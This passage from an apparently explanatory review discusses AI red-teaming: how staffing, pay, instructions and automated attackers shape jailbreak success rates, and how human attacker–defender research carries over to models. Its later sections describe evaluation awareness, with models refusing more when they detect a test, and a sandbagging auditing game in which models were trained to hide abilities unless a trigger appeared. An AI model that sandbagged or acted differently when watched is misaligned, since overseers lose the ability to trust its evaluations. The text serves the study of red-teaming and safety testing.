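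| Guo and colleagues | 127 | 33 to 52 attempts per task | Base pay plus a share of a bounty, usually $510 | Could refine attacks repeatedly | 36%, 12% and 7% of tasks succeeded |
| Sharma and colleagues | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | Up to $15,000 per report | Knew the system's design, some feedback on answers | No report answered all ten questions |
| Cunningham and colleagues | No total given | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | Up to $35,000 | Practice questions and grading criteria | One high-risk vulnerability, none answered all eight |

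The outcomes in these rows aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed. Competitors in the two agent contests could choose among many models and scenarios, and breaking a single rule counted as a success. Anthropic's participants needed one method that worked on a whole set of closely guarded questions. A crowd that easily succeeded in the agent contests might fail completely at Anthropic's task.

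The two Anthropic rows look more alike, but their questions, required number of answers and underlying models differed. Within the 2026 study, the fairest comparison is between the third version and the final one, which had the same revised rules. The exercise by Guo and colleagues supports the clearest comparison of all, because workers from the same pool attacked all three systems under the same pay scheme.

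The columns are also a fair guide to what developers should disclose in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's account of testing GPT-6 Astra describes the skills and access of the AI Security Institute's team, which helps a reader judge how serious the attack was. The number of people and the hours they worked would also help, provided the developer counts only those who took part. In Anthropic's 2025 test, fewer than half of the 405 red-teamers were active.

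Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of the system. They don't say in the acknowledgement which organisation tested which version, so a reader can't tell how much expert scrutiny the final version received.

### People and automated attackers

When human hours limit red-teaming, software can write the test questions. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a DeepMind language model to write half a million questions for a chatbot. A separate program flagged 3.7 percent of the replies, or 18,444, as offensive.

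The researchers then trained the attacking model to provoke offensive replies more often. The most aggressive version succeeded over 40 percent of the time, but 78 percent of its questions contained the same word. It repeated an approach that worked, much as a competitor might when the prize is for the most successes. A less aggressive version's questions were about as varied, and about as likely to provoke an offensive reply, as 2,598 questions that paid people had written for an earlier dataset.

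This was an impressive result for 2022, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to the people, who could not adapt their questions to this chatbot. About 36 percent of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 percent of the automated ones. Perez and colleagues conclude that people and software find different failures and should complement each other.

Nasr and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the automated search had attempted.

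| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All competitors pooled | 100% |
| Best competitor who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

The search did better than the other two competitors who tried every scenario. So the result that people beat software depends largely on counting hundreds of people as one attacker. The search and the best individual differed by only about two scenarios, and nobody controlled how much effort that person put into each one.

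The search ran only once per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs, so more runs would probably have helped. A second run might have raised the total to as much as 90 percent, or less if the search kept failing on the same hard scenarios. The search also tended to stop improving after 100 to 200 tries, so restarting might be a better use of time than continuing.

Counting attempts is an unfair way to compare people with software, because a person may spend half an hour thinking about one attempt while a program makes hundreds. Competitors as a group needed fewer attempts than the automated search, but they could still have been slower or more expensive. Comparing costs would help, as FAR.AI did when it ranked models by the estimated price of a jailbreak. An organiser with $5,000 could then decide whether to spend it on a week of an expert's time or on computing.

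An automated attacker's results also depend on how long it has trained. Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against an unchanging target, their improved version of GPT-5-Mini. The attacker rarely succeeded at first but steadily improved, and adding the monitor slowed its progress considerably. On a fixed set of attacks, safeguards like the monitor had done little for the improved model, and some had made it worse. Testing only with fixed attacks can therefore miss both the strengths and the weaknesses of a defence.

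Many of the best attackers will probably combine human and automated work. The experts who broke the third version of Anthropic's classifiers used automated tools, and some participants in the 2025 bounty used other language models to help develop attacks. When a red team is described as human, readers can therefore infer less than they used to about how extensively it could search for attacks.

### Changing only the instructions

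An organiser can rewrite a team's instructions for almost nothing. Feffer and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by simulating red-team exercises that differed only in their instructions. All of the attackers were language models, so the results can only suggest what might happen with people.

The researchers began with five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human red-teamers. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm: physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy. It also varied how precisely the instructions named the harm. The vaguest version might ask for physical harm in general, the middle one for loss of life, and the most precise one for help with a particular weapon. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each of the resulting 45 sets and tried every attack on five target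 models, making 22,500 runs. After the researchers removed failed runs, another model judged the remaining 20,812 replies.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate | How it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: low, medium, high | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% | Assigned by the researchers |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% | Measured afterwards |
| Examples: without, with | 14.4%, 21.7% | Came with the original instructions |
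| Definitions of harm: without, with | 18.7%, 15.1% | Came with the original instructions |

Naming the harm more precisely didn't have a consistent effect on the share of attacks that succeeded. For physical harm, the share fell from 14.6 percent with the vaguest instructions to 12.5 percent with the most precise. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 percent as instructions became more precise, then rose to 22.7 percent. One explanation for the drops is that precise instructions lead attackers straight to the subjects that developers guard most closely. But each kind of harm had only one example at the highest level of precision, so the rise for psychological harm may be due more to that example than to the precision of the instructions.

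Examples were associated with the biggest difference, perhaps because they give the attacker something to imitate. However, the researchers compared only five original sets of instructions, some with examples and some without, rather than adding or removing examples within a set. The sets with examples may have been better written in other ways. The same limitation applies to definitions of harm. Feffer and colleagues think these may have lowered success by triggering refusals, but a person is unlikely to refuse to continue after reading a definition of psychological harm.

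The finding about length is also weaker than it looks. The statistical analysis treated each of the 20,812 replies as a separate observation, but they came from only 45 sets of instructions, with about 460 replies per set. The analysis adjusted for the original five sets, the kind of harm and the target model, but not for each of the 45 sets, so a lucky choice of words in one set could be counted hundreds of times. If replies to the same set had a correlation of 0.01, the standard correction would reduce the 20,812 replies to the equivalent of about 3,700. Adjusting for the other properties also reversed the order in the table, with short instructions doing better than long ones.

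The experiment gives stronger evidence about the effect of the kind of harm tested, which the researchers did control. Switching to a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching to a different target model. Two companies could therefore get noticeably different results from identical chatbots if one asked about physical harm and the other about psychological harm. The main patterns also held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more advanced model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

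A little evidence from human testers suggests that examples help. Cunningham and colleagues say that giving bounty participants sample questions and grading criteria improved their submissions, though they changed the rewards at the same time. An organiser with 40 testers could easily run a proper test by randomly choosing 20 to receive instructions with examples, giving the other 20 the same instructions without them, and paying everyone equally. Counting the distinct failures each group found would show whether the examples had helped people search or had only encouraged them to copy.

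## Whether findings about human opponents hold when the opponent is a model

Most experiments on attackers and defenders had people on both sides. Someone planning an AI red team might hope to use the results anyway, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) offers some encouragement by calling AI red-teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of red-teaming in computer security. The argument for carrying the findings over goes like this:

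1. In contests between people, attackers and defenders behave differently.
2. The difference has identifiable causes.
3. Those causes are also present when a person attacks a model.
4. Attackers and defenders should therefore differ in the same way when the target is a model.

### What the contests establish

The evidence that attackers and defenders differ psychologically is stronger for groups than for individuals. Individuals spend less on attack than on defense, but the contest's incentives alone would produce roughly the same gap. Attacking a chatbot involves different incentives, so the gap could disappear even if people's psychology stayed the same.

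Experiments provide good evidence for some psychological causes, but they don't show how much of the overall gap each one explains. *Political games of attack and defence* (De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies in which people who cared more about others spent less on attack but not on defence. Giving people oxytocin, a hormone linked to such concern, also reduced attack and left defence unchanged. Attackers reasoned more about their opponents than defenders did, and when researchers briefly disrupted a brain region involved in this reasoning, attacks became more frequent.

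The conclusion also depends on being able to compare the defender's effort with the attacker's. An AI developer does most of the defensive work before an attack begins, by training the model and building safeguards, and the attacker then probes the result. In the contest, neither side sees the other's decision. A defender who decided first, where the attacker could see, could deter an attacker interested only in money. This doesn't predict what happens in AI red-teaming, where safeguards are imperfect and red-teamers are paid to attack. However, the contest's success rates depend on simultaneous decisions, which most AI red-teaming lacks.

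### Which causes remain

The table compares an ordinary chatbot with a human defender. Its judgements are inferences, because no experiment on attacks against a model has removed these causes one at a time.

| Possible cause | With a chatbot as the opponent |
|---|---|
| Cost of a failed attack | Weakened for people, nearly removed for software |
| Fear of retaliation | Removed |
| An opponent who anticipates | Weakened |
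| Free-riding | Preserved among attackers |
| Knowledge of how people decide | Weakened |

An attacker who cares only about money should make an attempt when its chance of success exceeds its cost divided by the reward. Suppose a successful jailbreak earns $500. A program that spends 10 cents per attempt should continue while each attempt has better than a 1 in 5,000 chance. A person who takes five minutes per attempt, and values that time at $30 an hour, should stop when the chance falls to 1 in 200. Failure is still expensive for skilled people, so they may hold back for the same reason as the attackers in the contest.

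Evidence about fear comes from a different game, described in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016). Two players have 500 yen each, and either can pay 100 yen to press a button that costs the other 400. Only the first press counts. Pressing earns nothing, so the only financial reason to do it is to stop the other player from pressing first. In an earlier study the paper cites, nearly half the participants pressed when both players could, but only one in 26 did when the opponent had no button. *War or Peace?* found that Americans answering hypothetical questions were similarly reluctant to strike opponents who could not strike them.

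A chatbot can't retaliate, so fear of retaliation doesn't affect red-teamers, who attack because it is their job. That fear also can't explain the results of the attacker–defender contest, since defenders there can only block an attack. Restraint out of concern for the opponent may matter more. Testers who don't believe a chatbot can be hurt have less reason to hold back, so they might attack harder than people in the contest do.

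Moisan and Gonzalez (2017), in *Security under Uncertainty*, found that human defenders had more trouble with simulated attackers who adapted than with attackers who moved at random. Attackers probably have more trouble with adaptive defenders too. A chatbot responds to each message, but it usually has no record of the same tester's earlier sessions and doesn't prepare for later ones. It may also reveal much more than a human defender would. Competitors in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use as it worked.

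Free-riding happens within the attacking team, so replacing the human opponent with a model shouldn't change it. A tester on a flat fee can still leave the hard work to colleagues. Coordination, which De Dreu and Gross also consider a problem for attacking groups, probably matters less against a model. In the group contest, three attackers had to contribute enough money in the same round to beat the defence, whereas one tester can break a chatbot even if the other two do nothing. On the defending side, free-riding can still occur among the staff who maintain the model's safeguards, though not in the model itself.

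Knowledge of how people decide is still partly useful, because models learn from human writing. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had language models play two simple games, including rock-paper-scissors. The models showed some human habits, such as changing their move according to the last result, but they applied these habits more rigidly than people do and responded less to changes in the game. A tester who expects human behaviour would therefore be right only some of the time. According to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people have no established expectations about how a language model will behave in a given task.

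This may be a small loss, since game theorists were poor at predicting human conflicts as well. Experience with similar targets seemed more useful. A tester can gain it quickly from a model that replies in seconds, and software can gain it faster still. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people consistently outperformed automated attackers, but *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model, trained against other models, that did substantially better than people. The researchers removed human-written attacks from a set of test environments and had the model write replacements, which succeeded more often on average than the originals. They caution that people may still find kinds of attack the model would not try.

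### Repetition, copies and updates

Another difference that the contest doesn't capture is that attackers can retry very cheaply against a model. In the contest's equilibrium, extra money does little for an attacker who is already fairly well funded. According to De Dreu and colleagues, the chance of winning stays about the same whether the attacker has a third less money than the defender or two-thirds more. But against a model that stays the same, an attacker who has the budget for ten times as many attempts will usually succeed more often.

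A model can also refuse a message one time and give a harmful reply to the same message the next, so a tester who tries an approach only once may discard one that would have worked later. Human defenders are inconsistent too, but a test on a security guard can't be repeated many times under identical conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, which depends on a stated description of the attacker.

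Copies of a model are identical, so a method that beats one should work about as well on any other with the same safeguards. By contrast, a con artist who fools one bank clerk has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious. The similarity between copies makes each failure more serious but testing more informative, because a developer can learn about many copies by testing one.

A developer can change every copy of a model overnight, which may leave a tester's experience out of date. After Guo and colleagues retrained a model, people broke it much less often than the original, so a tester who had practised only on the original would probably be overconfident about the new version. Past experience still has some value because many attacks work on more than one model, but someone hiring red-teamers might do well to ask which models they have attacked recently.

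### How people compete against machines

People may also behave differently just because the opponent is a machine. *Cost-benefit analysis*, an article on competition for resources, reports that people bid close to the rational amount against computers but tend to overpay against other people. In *The Anterior Insula Tracks Behavioral Entropy during an Interpersonal Competitive Game*, a small study, people were slightly less predictable against a human than against a computer. Being more predictable against a computer could be sensible, since there is little point in hiding a pattern from an opponent that isn't looking for one.

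Both results compare people with computers in general. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, separated the effect of the opponent from the effect of how it was described. In their study, 1,395 people competed in repeated auctions for a 100-point prize. Both bidders paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the prize. A player who had bid 95 against an opponent's 100 would lose 95 by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning, so bids could rise above the value of the prize.

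The opponent was another person, an AI agent trained to imitate human bidders, or an AI agent trained to play optimally. Ferraz and Houf also varied what they told people about the opponent, without lying to anyone. When people faced a human and had no information, the typical price was about 56 points. The effects of the descriptions, with the actual opponent held constant, were:

| What people learned about the opponent | Change in typical price |
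|---|---|
| It was or might be a human | 6.7 points higher |
| It was or might be an AI trained to play optimally | 8.8 points lower |
| It was or might be an AI trained to imitate humans | No clear effect |
| It was or might be "an AI" | No clear effect |

Facing either agent also lowered the price by about 9 points, but the human players' bidding hardly changed, so the drop seems to have come from the agents.

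A company that tells red-teamers its chatbot is extremely secure might discourage them in the same way, however secure the chatbot really is. That is speculative, because both bidders in the auction had the same role and each person played alone. Incentives could also outweigh the description. Guo's workers, who could win a bounty, made more attempts against the stronger model. People also may not believe what they are told. Of the participants told for certain that they were facing a human, 61 percent guessed after the last round that they had faced an AI.

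### Defences that respond to the attacker

The discussion so far assumes a chatbot that stays the same while people attack it. If a developer studies each week's attacks and fixes the weaknesses before the next week, attackers again face a human defender who anticipates them, and the model is more like that defender's equipment. Attackers then have a reason to save their best method until it matters most, as they do against any human defender who learns. A red team that has to report what it finds can't do this, so an exercise may make patching look more effective than it would be against criminals who keep their methods secret.

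Banning suspicious accounts makes failure risky for the attacker again. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of succeeding and an 8 percent chance of getting the account banned. Without bans, a patient attacker would eventually succeed. With bans, an attacker with one account has a 20 percent chance of succeeding before losing it, and one with five accounts has a 67 percent chance. Bans therefore deter people less when they can easily open another account. If the developer exempts a red team from bans, the results apply to an attacker with unlimited accounts.

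An agent that acts on its own could make the contest even more like one between humans. For example, an agent guarding a network might lock out an intruder or change the passwords during an attack. Researchers have built simpler opponents that adapt. In an experiment in *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*, people recruited online played the attacker against one of four computer defenders, with 40 people for each. One defender used a fixed strategy, another randomised its choices, and two tracked the attacker's choices to predict the next one. Being unpredictable helps against a defender that makes such predictions, as it does against a human. Attackers would fear retaliation only if the agent could harm them, for example by calling the police, and even then professional red-teamers with permission to attack would have little to fear.

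### Models that recognise a test

Human defenders who know about an exercise may be more careful than usual, which is a good reason for CISA's red team to begin some assessments without warning. A similar problem, called evaluation awareness, can arise when a model detects that it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported it in their own models. In the paper's experiments, a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones with at least moderate accuracy. A model may therefore process a test differently even if it never mentions being tested.

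In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models whether conversations came from tests or real use, and 24 did better than chance. Given one conversation of each kind, the best model would pick out the test about 71 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for people. Much of this ability seems to come from recognising formats such as multiple-choice questions. When the researchers separated format from purpose, the best score fell to 62 percent, and some models that had done well dropped to about chance.

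Nayan and colleagues tested whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. They put harmful requests to 35 models, which complied with an average of 18.0 percent of the requests in their original form. When the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the reply, the average fell to 13.2 percent. A red team whose tests were equally obvious would miss about a quarter of the failures that occur in ordinary use.

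Nayan and colleagues conclude that test results give an optimistic picture of a model's safety. But the models complied even less often, 12.2 percent of the time, when the prompt described the situation as real. They may have become more cautious at any sign that the answer mattered, whether or not that sign suggested a test. The averages also hide large differences between the models, most of which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

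Evaluation awareness makes a negative result less reassuring. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is about 1 percent. But if the model recognises 70 percent of the attempts as tests and always refuses those, only about 90 attempts tested its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on the success rate in ordinary use rises to about 3.3 percent. If it recognises 90 percent, the bound is about 10 percent. If it recognises all of them, the result provides no evidence about ordinary use, and more attempts of the same kind won't help. Evaluation awareness does not invalidate any model failures the team finds.

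The problem of models behaving differently when tested is probably smaller for jailbreaks than for tests of how agents behave. A request for help with a weapon looks suspicious whether it comes from a red-teamer or a criminal, so a model that becomes cautious is likely to do so with both. An agent that handles email for an invented company might behave well because the company looks fake, then behave differently at a real one. For these tests, a tester who can write convincing company emails may be as useful as one who is good at jailbreaks.

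### Red and blue roles in AI organisations

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming generative AI. They found that in several organisations the same people or units both attacked and defended, whereas research on attackers and defenders assumes that they are different people. One interviewee planned and ran simulated attacks, analysed the results, and suggested improvements to other departments. Another described a team that divided up areas to attack each day and afterwards worked out where and how to fix the problems. Three of the 17 were engineers who also served as red-teamers.

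There are good reasons to have the same people attack and repair a system. Someone who has built a system may know where to look for flaws, as the build-and-break contests suggest, and a small company may not be able to afford two teams. But people who have to repair the flaws they find have a reason to find fewer. It is also hard to compare attackers' and defenders' effort when the same person does both jobs.

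Some organisations keep their red and blue teams apart, but this doesn't guarantee a fair contest. An interviewee from an outsourced red team said that leaders became furious and ordered the attacks to stop because they wanted the blue team to win. A red team stopped in this way could have plenty of skill and time and still report very little. The attacker–defender contest has no equivalent of a manager who can call off the attack.

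Ren and colleagues found their interviewees through social networks and personal referrals, and five were university researchers, so the study can't show how common merged roles are in China or anywhere else. More than half the interviewees had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Larger developers may keep these roles separate, and outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute are clearly separate from the staff who build the safeguards. The interviews are still a good reason to ask who a company's red team reports to and whether its members also fix the flaws they find.

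### People on both sides of a model

In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and another team tries to find it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran one at the AI Security Institute with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging is when a model conceals its abilities during a test. A red team of three or four people trained some models to do worse than they could unless a hidden trigger was present. It also prepared harmless models, some with odd habits meant to cause false alarms. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging. The exercise was inspired by an earlier game by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues, in which the red team could not design harmless models to mislead the investigators.

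| Stage | Blue team's time | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 40 person-hours | Could read the models' answers and question them | Mostly successful, but missed one sandbagging model |
| Final game, first phase | 160 person-hours | Could also examine internal activity | 1 of 5 models judged correctly |
| Final game, second phase | 80 more person-hours | Could also retrain the models | 2 of 5 models judged correctly |

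The blue team did worse in the first phase of the final game than in the trial, even though it had four times as many hours and more access. This is probably mainly because the red team made only a token effort in the trial. For the final game, the red team chose tests and planted distractions based on the methods it expected the blue team to use. So when people prepare a model for a particular contest, a blue team can face as much anticipation as it would from a human opponent, even if the model itself doesn't adapt.

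With greater access, the blue team identified a sandbagging model that it had wrongly cleared in the first phase. The overall improvement is less impressive, because the team became less suspicious of the other sandbagging model, which it had judged correctly before. Its second correct judgement was of a harmless model that it gave a 49 percent chance of sandbagging, just below the 50 percent limit for a correct answer. The second phase added both time and access, so the game can't separate their effects.

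The blue team ran out of time before it could retrain every model on every test. Taylor and colleagues later found that doing so would probably have exposed the sandbagging model the team missed. But they warn that success after learning the answers is weak evidence that the team could have won. The game had only one blue team and did not vary its size or expertise, so we can't tell from it whether more people or different specialists would have done better. Models trained to underperform may also be easier or harder to catch than models that develop the behaviour by themselves.

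### The missing experiment

No published study seems to vary a team's staffing against both human and model opponents. Using only human players, Mifune and colleagues varied the number on each side of the button game and found that groups of three facing one person attacked about twice as often as players in the other combinations. Ferraz and Houf compared human and AI opponents, but each participant played alone.

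A useful experiment would give human defenders and a model the same job, such as answering customers' messages without revealing a confidential discount code. The organiser would randomly assign attackers to work alone or in teams of four, against either a person or the model, with the same time limit, messaging system and pay. If teams of four did much better than individuals against people but not against the model, findings about team size against people would not carry over to the model. The organiser would also record hours and attempts to show whether any difference came from effort or from how well attackers used their time.

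The organiser would also need to vary what attackers learn about their opponent, as Ferraz and Houf did, and ask them during the exercise what they believe about it. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether attackers were responding to the model's behaviour or only to the belief that they faced a machine. Another group could face a model that the developer repairs between rounds. To study expertise, the organiser could keep team size fixed and compare experienced attackers with people who know the company's business.

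The experiment would be expensive. Suppose working in a team of four raises the success rate from 30 to 50 percent against people, and from 30 to 70 percent against the model. Reliably detecting the difference between those two gains would take about 170 individuals or teams in each of the four basic conditions, or roughly 1,700 attackers. A cheaper first step would be to repeat the group version of the attacker–defender contest with some human defenders replaced by software trained to imitate them. If attackers contributed the same amount in both versions, whether the opponent is human would probably matter less than the rules. The effects of easy repetition and model updates would still need to be tested on a real model.
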